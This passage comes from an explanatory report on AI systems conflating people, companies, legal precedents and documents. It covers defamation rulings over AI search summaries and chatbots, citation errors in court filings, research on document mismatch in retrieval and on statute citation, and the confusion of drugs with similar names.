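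The most detailed court judgment on a conflation by an AI search summary comes from Germany. A Munich publishing house trades online as Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary publishes books and magazines about technology and history under the name GeraMond. In January 2026, a Google search for "Verlagshaus24" and the German word for "scam" produced two damaging AI Overviews. In the proceedings, Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested this search when someone typed the company's name.

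The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both Overviews. The first answered "Ja" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious practices, "especially" subscription traps, then named two other businesses in brackets, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. Six days later, the second stated that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24. It also mentioned unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that customers could not remember. Both Overviews cited a warning published by a law firm. The publishers told the court they had no connection to either business.

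The names are very similar. Verlagshaus means "publishing house", Medienverlag means "media publisher", and both names end in 24. But some of the accusations may have originated in complaints about Verlagshaus24 itself. Google pointed to reviews and forum posts in which its customers complained, for example, about paying for subscriptions they never received. The accusations about phone calls and gold packages seem clearly to have been transferred from one company to another. The complaints about digital subscriptions could mix both companies' records, and they are much harder to assess when a summary merges the two companies.

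On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. Google may not repeat the listed accusations, and each violation can cost it up to €250,000. The court refused a few requests, including a ban on the general statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, and ordered the publishers to pay a fifth of the court fees.

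### Whether the words state a fact

Defamation law protects people and companies against false statements that damage their reputation. Its rules differ between countries, but courts usually have to decide whether the words state a fact, whom they identify, who published them and how much fault the claimant must prove.

In Keene's case, Google argued that Overviews are not statements of fact but starting points for research. This argument has some merit, since a reader who knows how language models work may treat any answer as a lead to check. A similar argument succeeded in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had told the journalist Fred Riehl that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. No such accusation existed against Walters, and there is no known accusation against anyone he could have been confused with, so ChatGPT fabricated the claim.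 According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Riehl testified that he did not believe the answer at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

The argument is weaker for most cases of conflation. Riehl had the real court document and could see that it did not contain the accusation. A concert organiser who looks up "MacIsaac" and "sexual assault" will find genuine reports of convictions, and may stop checking. The Sipekne'katik First Nation evidently believed the Overview, since it cancelled a concert over it. An answer that begins with "Yes", as in the Munich case, also reads more like a conclusion than a suggestion for further research.

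### Whom the words identify

In most of these cases, the false statement names the claimant, so it is easy to show whom it is about. This is harder when a statement is true of one person but readers take it to be about another.

England's Court of Appeal decided such a case in *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940). The *Daily Express* had reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old man from Camberwell, London, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman of that name, but a hairdresser called Harold Newstead, of about the same age, also lived in Camberwell, and he sued. The newspaper had not known that the hairdresser existed, and it had left out the barman's occupation and address, either of which would have told the two men apart.

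The court held that the newspaper could be liable if reasonable readers would take the words to refer to the hairdresser, even though the report was true of the barman and the newspaper's intention was innocent. Sir Wilfrid Greene, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that the publisher should bear the risk of a coincidence because it can reduce that risk by identifying its subject properly. The jury had assessed the hairdresser's damages at one farthing, a quarter of an old penny.

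Suppose the daughter in the invented example asks about Ellen Marsh, the nurse, and the assistant replies only that "a court convicted Ellen Marsh of fraud in 2019". The sentence is true of the bookkeeper, so the FActScore measure described earlier would pass it. But English defamation law depends on what the reader would understand, and under *Newstead* the nurse could still argue that the daughter would reasonably take the sentence to be about the nurse. Adding "of Bristol, a bookkeeper" would remove most of the legal risk.

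Later law has softened this rule. In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a judge refused to extend it to a woman who closely resembled a model in an advertisement for a pornographic website, because a publisher could not realistically check every photograph for lookalikes. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher who did not know or have reason to believe that its words referred to the claimant can avoid a trial by offering a correction, an apology and compensation. Since the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm. An answer that only the daughter reads might not meet that test, though it might if the model gave it to the nurse's employer.

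In Munich, Google argued that the parent company's name did not appear in the Overviews and that the subsidiary's appeared only in brackets. The court held that both companies were still identifiable from the first Overview, and the parent also from the second. Customers who know the Verlagshaus24 shop could recognise its owner without seeing the registered company name.

### Who is speaking

A search engine normally has good legal protection when it links to other people's falsehoods. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011) that a hyperlink alone does not publish the material behind it. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in MacIsaac's case, told the National Post that he found it hard to see how Google could avoid being treated as a publisher when an Overview produces its own summary of web pages. There is no judgment in that case, so this is one experienced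 lawyer's prediction.

Google argued the opposite in Munich, saying that an Overview merely displays third-party information automatically and that Google should therefore be liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. In its view, the publishers' complaint had not done so, because Google had no way of knowing whether Verlagshaus24 was connected to the other businesses, and a bare denial does not make a legal violation obvious. These points are serious because a search engine cannot investigate every company's trading names, and dishonest businesses would use removal on demand to hide real complaints.

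The court nevertheless treated the Overviews as Google's own content, so Google was directly liable and could not use the protection that EU law gives hosts and search engines for material supplied by others. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes how the court distinguished a 2018 ruling on ordinary search results. A search operator has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages it lists and can't investigate their claims, but Google can compare an Overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. The court also considered Overviews less necessary than search itself because users can already find their way through the "flood of data" with ordinary results, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

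Comparing an Overview with its sources is especially useful for catching conflation. If a web page falsely accuses a company and the Overview repeats the accusation accurately, the comparison won't reveal the error. But if the source is about Medienverlag24 and the Overview is about Verlagshaus24, the comparison will show that the names differ. A check would still need a way to decide whether both names belong to one business, which is the record-linkage problem again, but it could at least flag that the Overview had treated them as one without support from the source.

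Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google said the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. The decision is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, so other courts can rule differently. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares it with a decision of the Regional Court Berlin II, which also concerned AI Overviews. The facts of that case were different, but it raised the same central question of when a platform must treat an AI feature's output as its own statement.

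An older German ruling, issued by the Regional Court of Kiel in 2024, involved a simpler kind of automation. A business-information website's software had mistakenly attached a notice about another company to the claimant's entry. The entry wrongly indicated that the claimant, a healthy company, faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the website's operator directly liable, even though no employee had made the match. Together with the Munich decision, this ruling suggests that at least some German courts give little weight to automation as a defense.

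In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for information that someone else provides. Whether it covers a summary written by the service's own model is disputed. The two US rulings of 2026 do little to resolve this. In its motion in *Starbuck v. Google*, Google relied on other arguments and assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

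### How much fault a claimant must prove

*Newstead* imposed liability without fault, which US law does not allow for ordinary news reporting. A private person such as the nurse would generally have to prove at least negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and does not require spite.

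Walters failed on both standards. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a chatbot it knew would sometimes produce falsehoods. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument because accepting it would have amounted to strict liability, which Georgia's negligence standard does not permit. OpenAI had also worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. From a developer's perspective, the result is reasonable because every language model makes some errors, and no one could offer one if knowing that were enough for liability.

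The two rulings of 2026 came at an earlier stage, before the parties had exchanged evidence. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's chatbots generated accusations that he had committed crimes, including sexual assault and a shooting, and cited sources that did not exist. He does not allege that the chatbots confused him with another person, so the case is about fabrication, but a claimant who had been confused with someone else would face the same legal tests.

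| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Keene v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Georgia state court, May 2025 | Delaware state court, July 2026 | Federal court in Illinois, September 2026 |
| Stage | After evidence | Before evidence | Before evidence |
| Readers | One, who did not believe it | Two unnamed people who asked about it, and possibly many more (alleged) | Named people who saw the results (alleged) |
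| Warning to the company beforehand | No evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew | Letters to Google's lawyers in July and August 2025 (alleged) | Complaints from May 2025, followed by a private apology (alleged) |
| Disclaimer | Shown to the reader | Left for later | Disputed |
| Result | OpenAI won | Claim proceeds | Part of the claim proceeds |

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explains that a Delaware claim can proceed at this stage if success is possible, and that the court must accept the claimant's factual allegations as true. Starbuck alleges that the chatbot admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that it was odd to trust this figure from a system that Starbuck accuses of constant falsehood. A language model normally has no access to such records, so it probably made up the number too. Adams replied that the court could not assume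 so without evidence.

Google's other objections may prove stronger at trial. Starbuck must then show by clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the output, not just the company, acted with actual malice. That is difficult when no employee chose the words. For now, Adams has held that earlier warnings could support an inference of knowledge. A jury might find recklessness if Google's staff knew about the false statements and could have stopped them but did nothing.

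Keene's case tests this argument more directly. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which Adams describes as a higher bar than Delaware's. Bot Mutiny reports that the Illinois court treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. He alleges that he told Google about the life sentence in May 2025 and that an Overview repeated it in June 2026. If he proves both, Google will have to explain why an error it knew about came back. But a warning about the life sentence wouldn't show that Google knew the model would later describe him as a gun dealer and a kingpin.

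This makes a specific complaint valuable to anyone confused with a namesake. The nurse could send the developer her date of birth and the court report that gives the bookkeeper's. The company could not then claim it had no reason to suspect a mistake. But people can complain only if they know about the accusation, and many, like MacIsaac, learn of it after it has harmed them.

Under German law, a court can order someone to stop making an unlawful statement without finding fault, but it can award damages only if it finds fault. The Munich publishers asked for an injunction, so they quickly obtained a favorable ruling, which Walters could not get in nearly two years. The injunction does not compensate them for any lost customers.

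### Disclaimers and corrections

Many Overviews carry a notice that AI responses "may include mistakes". The Georgia court gave weight to such warnings when deciding how a reasonable person would read the output and how careful OpenAI had been. Adams declined to consider Google's warnings yet, because nothing before the court showed what they contained or which users saw them. In Keene's case, the parties dispute whether a disclaimer appeared at all. According to ASIS International, the Munich court held that telling users to verify the information was not enough to protect Google.

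A general warning is a weak safeguard against conflation in particular, because it applies equally to every sentence. Readers can't tell from it that the details of Battle's career are right and his prison sentence is wrong. The best argument for the companies is that any source of information has the same limits, and that adults can learn to treat AI summaries as cautiously as they treat gossip or anonymous reviews. People may learn this in time, but the First Nation's decision shows that they could not yet be relied on to be that cautious in December 2025.

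A correction is more effective when it names both parties. After the publishers complained, Google began to show different Overviews, which warned against confusing the publishers' business with the dubious one "mentioned in a similar context". The warning about the Newfoundland man works in the same way. Google argued in Munich that such revisions, made through machine learning, had removed any risk of repetition. The publishers replied that a search on 10 February, eight days after their lawyers' letter, had still returned a largely similar text. They also wanted a binding promise backed by a penalty, because the answer could change again. The court sided with the publishers.

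The improved Overview still puts MacIsaac's name next to the accusation, so someone who searches for him may learn of the false claim from the correction. Blocking a name altogether avoids this, but it also hides all true information about that person and anyone else with the same name.

### The duty of accuracy in EU law

European data protection law offers another way to challenge false statements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 16, people can demand correction of an error as minor as a wrong birth date, without proving damage to their reputation. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the Munich court did not apply it to the publishers. The nurse would be covered, and in the UK a domestic version of the same rules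 would apply.

It is less clear how the accuracy duty applies to a language model. In 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could block the information but not correct it. Correction is difficult because a model's weights mix facts about different people. Companies can also argue that the accuracy required depends on purpose, and that a tool offered for drafting text need not be as accurate as a credit file. A task force of Europe's data protection authorities observed in 2024 that people are likely to take ChatGPT's output about individuals as accurate. It concluded that warnings about unreliability are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy duty on their own.

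A second noyb complaint, from 2025, is also a borderline case of conflation. ChatGPT had falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his sons. It gave his home town and number of children correctly, but nobody has identified another man whose crime it could have attributed to him.

Conflation raises a problem for the right to correction that such fabrication does not. The record of the bookkeeper's conviction and the articles about the nurse are all accurate, so a developer that searched its training data for an error about the nurse would find nothing to correct. The false link between the two women may exist only in the answer, which the system generates anew each time someone asks. To comply with a correction request, the developer would have to change how the system matches documents to the two Ellen Marshes, or check each answer for that mistake before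 showing it.

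## Legal precedents mistaken for one another

In English-speaking countries, lawyers argue largely from precedents, earlier decisions that a court must follow or at least consider. A language model can confuse two precedents, as it can two people. *Newstead* and *O'Shea*, the English defamation cases about a namesake and a lookalike, would be easy to mix up because both claimants complained of material that was about someone else. If a lawyer relies on the mix-up, the court may apply a rule that does not come from the cited case.

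### Four kinds of citation error

A citation gives the volume and page where a decision begins. *Newstead*, for example, begins on page 377 of the first King's Bench volume for 1940. A lawyer who uses a model to help cite precedents can make four errors, shown here with invented examples.

| Error | Example | Conflation? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Newstead v Evening Courier* (1951), which no court decided | No, fabrication |
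| Real citation under another case's name | *O'Shea v MGN*, with the volume and page of *Newstead* | Yes, if both cases exist |
| Real quotation or holding credited to the wrong case | "In *Newstead*, the court refused to make publishers liable for lookalikes" (that was *O'Shea*) | Yes |
| Real case that does not support the point | "*Newstead* makes a newspaper liable only if it knew the claimant existed" | No, a misreading |

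*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives a similar list drawn from American court filings. Its example of the second error comes from *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a federal case in Pennsylvania. The plaintiff's lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a Pennsylvania decision of 27 March 2019. The citation included a number from Westlaw, a commercial database of American law, but that number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided the next day.

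A citation that leads to a different case is only weak evidence that a model confused the two. Volumes of law reports have few empty pages, so a made-up page number will usually fall inside some real opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Lexis plans to label fictional case names that carry a real but unrelated citation. Those cases are fabricated, and their citations match real ones by chance. The error is conflation only if the case name is also real, and even then the model may just have got a digit wrong.

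The third and fourth errors look the same to someone who reads only the cited case, because the quotation or rule is missing from it either way. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a defamation claimant must show exactly what was said and where it came from. Liu and colleagues report that *Blackwell* contains no such rule. If another Pennsylvania decision does, the brief credited a real holding to the wrong case. A checker would have to search the other decisions to find out, which takes much longer than reading the cited case.

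Mix-ups are easier to trace in a code of numbered articles. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI agents, gives the example of a model citing Article 1062 of China's Civil Code for the rule on joint marital debts. Article 1062 covers joint marital property, and joint debts are covered in Article 1064, so the model probably attributed a real rule to a nearby article. *LexAgentHallu* groups this error with all other citations of real sources that are inapplicable or wrongly described.

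### What the court records count

The best-known record of such errors is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI output. Vaquill, a legal data company, reports that the database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. American cases involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

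The database has separate labels for fabricated cases, false quotes, misrepresentations of real cases, and cases that are out of date, according to Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed on 8 May 2026 break down as follows. A decision can have several labels, and two of these had none.

| Label | Decisions out of 50 |
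|---|---|
| Fabricated | 42 |
| Misrepresented | 15 |
| False quotes | 12 |
| Misrepresented or false quotes, with nothing fabricated | 6 |

These decisions cover only about two weeks, but Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also found that fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination between May 2023 and mid-December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

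No label is specific to conflation. A holding taken from another case would probably be labelled misrepresented, and a quotation taken from another case would probably be labelled a false quote, but both labels also cover errors with other causes. A real citation under the wrong case name could easily be labelled fabricated, because a search for the two together finds nothing. The 21 decisions with at least one false quote or misrepresentation therefore might include conflation, but they can't be used to measure how common it is.

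Court records probably also understate errors about real cases, because an opponent can expose an invented case with one failed search but has to read a real one to discover that the filing describes it incorrectly. The totals don't give an error rate either, since nobody knows how many filings contain errors that no one challenged.

### Errors in briefs and in a judge's order

The first widely reported incident, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), was mostly fabrication. Two New York lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. A real case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, has a similar name, but UNC Law Library notes that it has no connection with the invented one. Apart from the name, nothing in the false case seems to come from the real one, so it does not meet the test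 for conflation.

The case did later lead to a kind of conflation in the legal databases. The judge had attached the false *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis imported its text and added links to the citations in it, then replaced the text with an image a few days later. Both have since had trouble with other invented cases, sometimes linking one to a real case on a different matter that has the same citation.

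False quotations can remain after an attempt to correct them. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an order of 18 May 2026 about seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings they were attributed to or misrepresented them. A law clerk had caught other false quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. When a quotation isn't in the cited case, a clerk still has to find out whether it comes from another case or from none, and a model without access to the opinions can't reliably tell.

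In *Payne v. State*, a trial court's order contained false authorities. On 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated the order and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry names a prosecutor and a judge as the AI users and lists two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. It doesn't specify which authorities appeared in the order, or whether the judge used an AI tool or adopted text supplied by the prosecutor. The sanctions included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court.

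Such cases are rare. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) used the same database to count four American incidents involving judges in 2025 and four more by late July 2026. They matter more than their number suggests because a judge's order takes effect unless someone appeals, whereas an opponent can answer a brief before the court rules on it.

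### Matching names to citations

False case citations have become less common in ChatGPT since GPT-3.5, but the decline has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates don't separate invented cases from mismatched ones, and OpenAI has since replaced all of the models tested.

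Later models also cited more obscure cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. Obscure cases can make a legal argument more precise, but they are harder to verify. They are also the most prone to overshadowing, because little training text discusses them.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI agents could find citation errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and put errors into half of them. They made one type of error, a mismatch, by giving a case the name or citation of another real case, which conflates the two. Four of the five models they ran in their own search system found more than 80% of the mismatches. GPT-5, the best of the five at finding errors, also caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings.

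The second result may not apply to borrowed holdings. The researchers mostly created misrepresentations by changing a brief's description of a case to make it wrong, and they did not deliberately credit one case with another's holding. A borrowed holding is harder to spot in one respect, because a checker may recognise it as correct law without opening the cited case.

The agents also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. One reason is that CourtListener, the free database the agents searched, lacked 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of those, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0%. Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in a different system, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors.

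### How a search returns the wrong document

A search step can also give a model text from the wrong legal source, because a standard retriever embeds each chunk of a document separately from the rest. Reuter and colleagues tested a system that split documents into chunks of up to 500 characters, at paragraph or sentence breaks where possible, and returned the k chunks most similar to each question.

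The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings q and c:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q · c is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |q| and |c| are the lengths of the two embeddings. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

One of the test questions asks whether a non-disclosure agreement with the company Evelozcity allows the other party to develop similar information independently. Suppose an embedding had just four numbers, measuring how much a text concerns confidentiality, independent development, Evelozcity and a second company, ROI Corporation. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) The question's embedding might then be (2, 2, 1, 0). The clause that answers it mentions neither company, so its embedding is (2, 2, 0, 0), and the same standard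 clause in ROI's agreement has the same embedding. Both clauses score 8/(3 × 2.83), or 0.94. Naming Evelozcity in the question doesn't raise the right clause's score above the other's, because neither clause contains the name.

In the test, the system returned the heading of ROI's agreement. A model that answered from that agreement could describe its terms accurately and still mislead Evelozcity's business partner.

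Reuter and colleagues calculate document-level retrieval mismatch from these k chunks:

mismatch = (chunks from wrong documents among the top k) / k

If a search returns four chunks and only one is from Evelozcity's agreement, the mismatch rate is 75%. The rate depends on the number of chunks retrieved, k, as well as on the quality of the search. An agreement of 10,000 characters yields about 20 chunks, so even a perfect search for 64 chunks must take 44 from other documents, a mismatch rate of 69%. Rates are therefore comparable only when k is the same.

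The researchers used four collections: general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and the privacy policies of mobile apps. The mismatch rate above 95% reported earlier was for the non-disclosure agreements. Choosing chunks at random from 362 agreements of equal length would give a mismatch rate of 99.7%, so the standard search was only a little better than chance at finding the right non-disclosure agreement.

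### Adding a summary to every chunk

To fix this, Reuter and colleagues restore some of the context that cutting removes. A language model summarizes each document in about 150 characters, and the software adds that summary to the start of every chunk from the document before computing the embeddings. In the four-number example, the clause from Evelozcity's agreement becomes (2, 2, 1, 0) and scores 1.00, while ROI's becomes (2, 2, 0, 1) and scores 0.89. In the real test, with a one-sentence summary that named Evelozcity, the search found the right agreement and one of the two passages that answered the question.

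Across the four collections, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch rate. The table gives the results with summaries for different lengths, averaged over seven values of k from 1 to 64. Precision is the share of the retrieved text that belongs to the answer, and recall is the share of the answer's text that the search retrieved.

| Chunk length (characters) | Summary length (characters) | Mismatch | Precision | Recall |
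|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 20.7% | 10.6% | 23.4% |
| 200 | 300 | 23.5% | 8.1% | 22.9% |
| 500 | 150 | 19.3% | 11.0% | 41.8% |
| 500 | 300 | 20.6% | 8.5% | 37.8% |
| 800 | 150 | 35.0% | 7.8% | 42.9% |
| 800 | 300 | 29.7% | 6.8% | 43.9% |

Mismatch was highest for the longest chunks, perhaps because a short summary has little influence on the embedding of a long text. Doubling the summary's length reduced mismatch for those chunks but slightly increased it for shorter ones. Even with the best combination, about a fifth of the chunks came from the wrong document.

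Searches with more detailed summaries were generally no better than searches with the simple ones. Two legal scholars designed the template for the detailed summaries, which asked for features that distinguish one agreement from another, such as the parties, the duration and the exceptions. For the Evelozcity question, searches with these summaries found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph, which doesn't answer the question. The researchers suggest that a dense summary may obscure the content of the chunk, or that a small embedding model can't represent both. Giving some weight to exact keyword matches reduced mismatch a little further, to 18.2% at best, but precision and recall fell at that setting.

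The method works only if the summary and the question share a distinguishing detail. The Evelozcity question names the company, but a lawyer who asks only whether "the agreement" allows independent development gives the search no name to match. Party names also can't distinguish two agreements between the same parties. The study measured only what the search returned, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the summaries would prevent.

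### The right statute but the wrong article

A statute can contain hundreds of articles, so a model has to find the right article as well as the right document. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, tested this with 300 multiple-choice questions from the Polish entrance exams for legal training, whose answer key gives the article behind each correct answer. Cengiz asked a small Gemini model to answer each question and name the article, and varied the text in its prompt.

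| Text supplied to the model | Correct article named |
|---|---|
| The correct article | 70.3% |
| None | 47.0% |
| Random articles from the correct act | 37.7% |
| Random articles | 25.3% |

When given articles from the right act, the model named the correct article less often than when given no text. It got 46 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text, and 18 right that it had previously got wrong, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Cengiz concludes that plausible but wrong provisions displace the model's existing knowledge. An assistant that finds the right act but not the right article could therefore do worse than one that doesn't search.

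The last row shows that articles chosen at random lowered the score more than articles from the right act, so a close resemblance to the correct article can't be the main cause of the drop. The model may tend to cite whatever articles are in its prompt. The articles from the right act also sometimes included the correct one by chance, which would have raised their score. A fairer test of resemblance would compare similar and dissimilar wrong articles, with the correct one always left out.

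The model's answers were affected much less than its citations. It chose the correct option for 92.7% of the questions with no text supplied, and for between 89.3% and 97.7% with the search methods that Cengiz tried. A reader who knew that the answer was right might therefore see no reason to check the cited article.

Having the correct article somewhere in the prompt mattered more than having it first. Cengiz's most precise search ranked it first for 72.3% of the questions whose article was in the collection, but the model then named the right article only 67.3% of the time. A cheaper search ranked it first for 51.9%, yet the model named the right article 70.3% of the time, as often as when Cengiz supplied it directly. The cheaper search relied on the name of the act, which every exam question includes, so it might do worse on questions from clients who don't know which law applies.

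### Similar passages in case law

Judgments pose the same problem as statutes, because one judgment can settle several questions. The *Bosman* ruling of the EU's Court of Justice is best known for freeing footballers to change clubs. It also deals with the court's jurisdiction and with how far back its rulings apply, so a lawyer who cites it has to give the right paragraph as well as the right case.

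*LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) tests whether software can take a paragraph from one of this court's judgments, with its citations removed, and find the earlier paragraphs that it cited. For 69 of these queries, the researchers measured how many of the query's words occurred in the same order in each of about 471,000 candidate paragraphs. For about 67% of the queries, some other paragraph scored higher than any the researchers had marked as relevant.

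That figure is not an error rate, because the court often repeats its own formulas, and some of the higher-scoring paragraphs may state the same rule and be acceptable to cite. A search can also succeed despite a strong distractor. In the main test, a standard keyword method searched nearly 594,000 candidates and placed at least one cited paragraph in its top ten results for 77% of queries.

Reordering the results with a second model doesn't always help. Three text-comparison language models made the EU rankings worse, while in Cengiz's study a Gemini model raised the share of first-place articles that were correct from 44.7% to 72.3%. Gemini's ability to follow instructions and compare 40 candidates together may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed.

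Embeddings can match a question to a case on the same subject even when the people involved have different roles. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) is a test with 532 questions on Canadian case law. In one question, a person asks what can be done about an ex-partner who keeps entering their home. Two of the systems returned a passage about police entering a murder suspect's home without permission. Both texts involve police, a home and an unwelcome entry, but the police enter the home in the case, whereas they try to help in the question. A model that applied the rules on police searches to the ex-partner would get the law wrong even if it quoted the case accurately.

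The researchers also checked the answers that three models wrote from retrieved cases. Between 23% and 29% of the claims had no support in the documents. In a sample of 25 such claims from one system, about 60% were reasonable syntheses and the rest were hallucinations. In a second sample, from a model that was given the correct documents, 58% were hallucinations. These included claims credited to the wrong document and claims that confused general law with the facts of one case. The samples are too small to estimate how often either error occurs.

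A mismatch measure designed for contracts would be too strict for precedents. A question about Evelozcity's terms can be answered from only one agreement, but several precedents may support the same legal point. Legal experts reviewed the results for 30 of the Canadian questions and judged some cases missing from the answer key to be relevant. Citing one of those cases is fine as long as the brief describes what that case decided.

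### Commercial research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have presented retrieval as a remedy for false citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The results, first released in 2024, showed hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. These rates disproved the strongest advertising claims of the time, but they describe early versions of the products.

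In the more recent Vals report, the accuracy of legal research tools fell by 14 percentage points when a question required a survey of the law in all 50 American states, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Conflation would explain the fall, since many states have similar statutes with different details. LLRX instead attributes it to training data containing much less about state law and lower courts than about major federal cases. The accuracy score doesn't show which explanation is right, because a tool loses the same credit whether it presents Ohio's rule as Iowa's or makes up a rule.

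Court records show that lawyers still need to check what specialised tools produce. Vaquill found 30 to 40 American cases involving lawyers in which the database names a product sold for legal work. In *Hill v. Workday*, for instance, Charlotin lists one fabricated case and one misrepresented case from a lawyer who used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. But in most cases nobody has identified the tool, and a lawyer facing a fine has a reason to blame the software. The records don't show how many correct filings lawyers prepared with the same products, so we can't tell from them which tool is safest.

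## Confused drug names and patient records

A mix-up between two drugs may go unnoticed until the patient has taken the wrong one for weeks, whereas an opponent who checks a lawyer's citations can expose a confused precedent before the court rules. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses mixed up drugs long before they had language models. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) describes a family doctor who prescribed mercaptopurine, a leukaemia drug, to an infant who needed mercaptamine for cystinosis, a rare metabolic disease. After a month on the drug, the infant had a shortage of every type of blood cell, but later recovered fully.

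WHO's *Medication safety for look-alike, sound-alike medicines* attributes drug mix-ups to similar spelling, sound and packaging. In Karachi, a pharmacist misunderstood a prescription for methylcobalamin, a form of vitamin B12, and a 75-year-old woman took 200 mg of the cancer and arthritis drug methotrexate instead. Khan, Batool and colleagues (2022) report in *A Fatal Fate* that she developed kidney failure and sepsis.

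### How many errors come from similar names

Bryan and colleagues repeat a common estimate that confusable names account for up to one in four medication errors. Most of the same researchers later looked for the estimate's origin. In *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors*, Bryan, Aronson and colleagues call it "a rather shaky upper ceiling", because the papers that state it cite a list of similar names, a commentary, or studies that found a lower share. Similar names accounted for 6% of reported medication events involving children in US emergency departments, 7% of near misses in another study and 15% of reported vaccine errors.

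The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Linked to Drug Name Confusion* (2004) opens with the 25% figure, but wrong-drug errors involving similar names made up about 4% of the state's own reports. Wrong-drug errors accounted for 11% of the reports, and 34% of those errors involved similar names.

Rates per prescription are even less certain. A hospital in Delhi attributed 244 errors in 113,346 prescriptions to confused brand names, or 0.2%. The review prints this as 0.0022%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.0022. A US study found 395 alerts to possible mix-ups in 1.42 million prescriptions, or 0.03%, but it covered only 22 pairs of names. The review applies the Delhi rate to the UK to estimate 2.2 million errors a year, which assumes that British brand names and pharmacies resemble those of one Indian hospital.

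Most of these errors do no recorded harm. According to *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors*, US reports from 2003 to 2006 included 26,604 name confusions, of which 1.4% harmed the patient. Reporting was voluntary, so neither number gives a true rate. A specialist told MDedge that nobody can say what share of fatal medication errors involve confused names.

### Names that are similar by design

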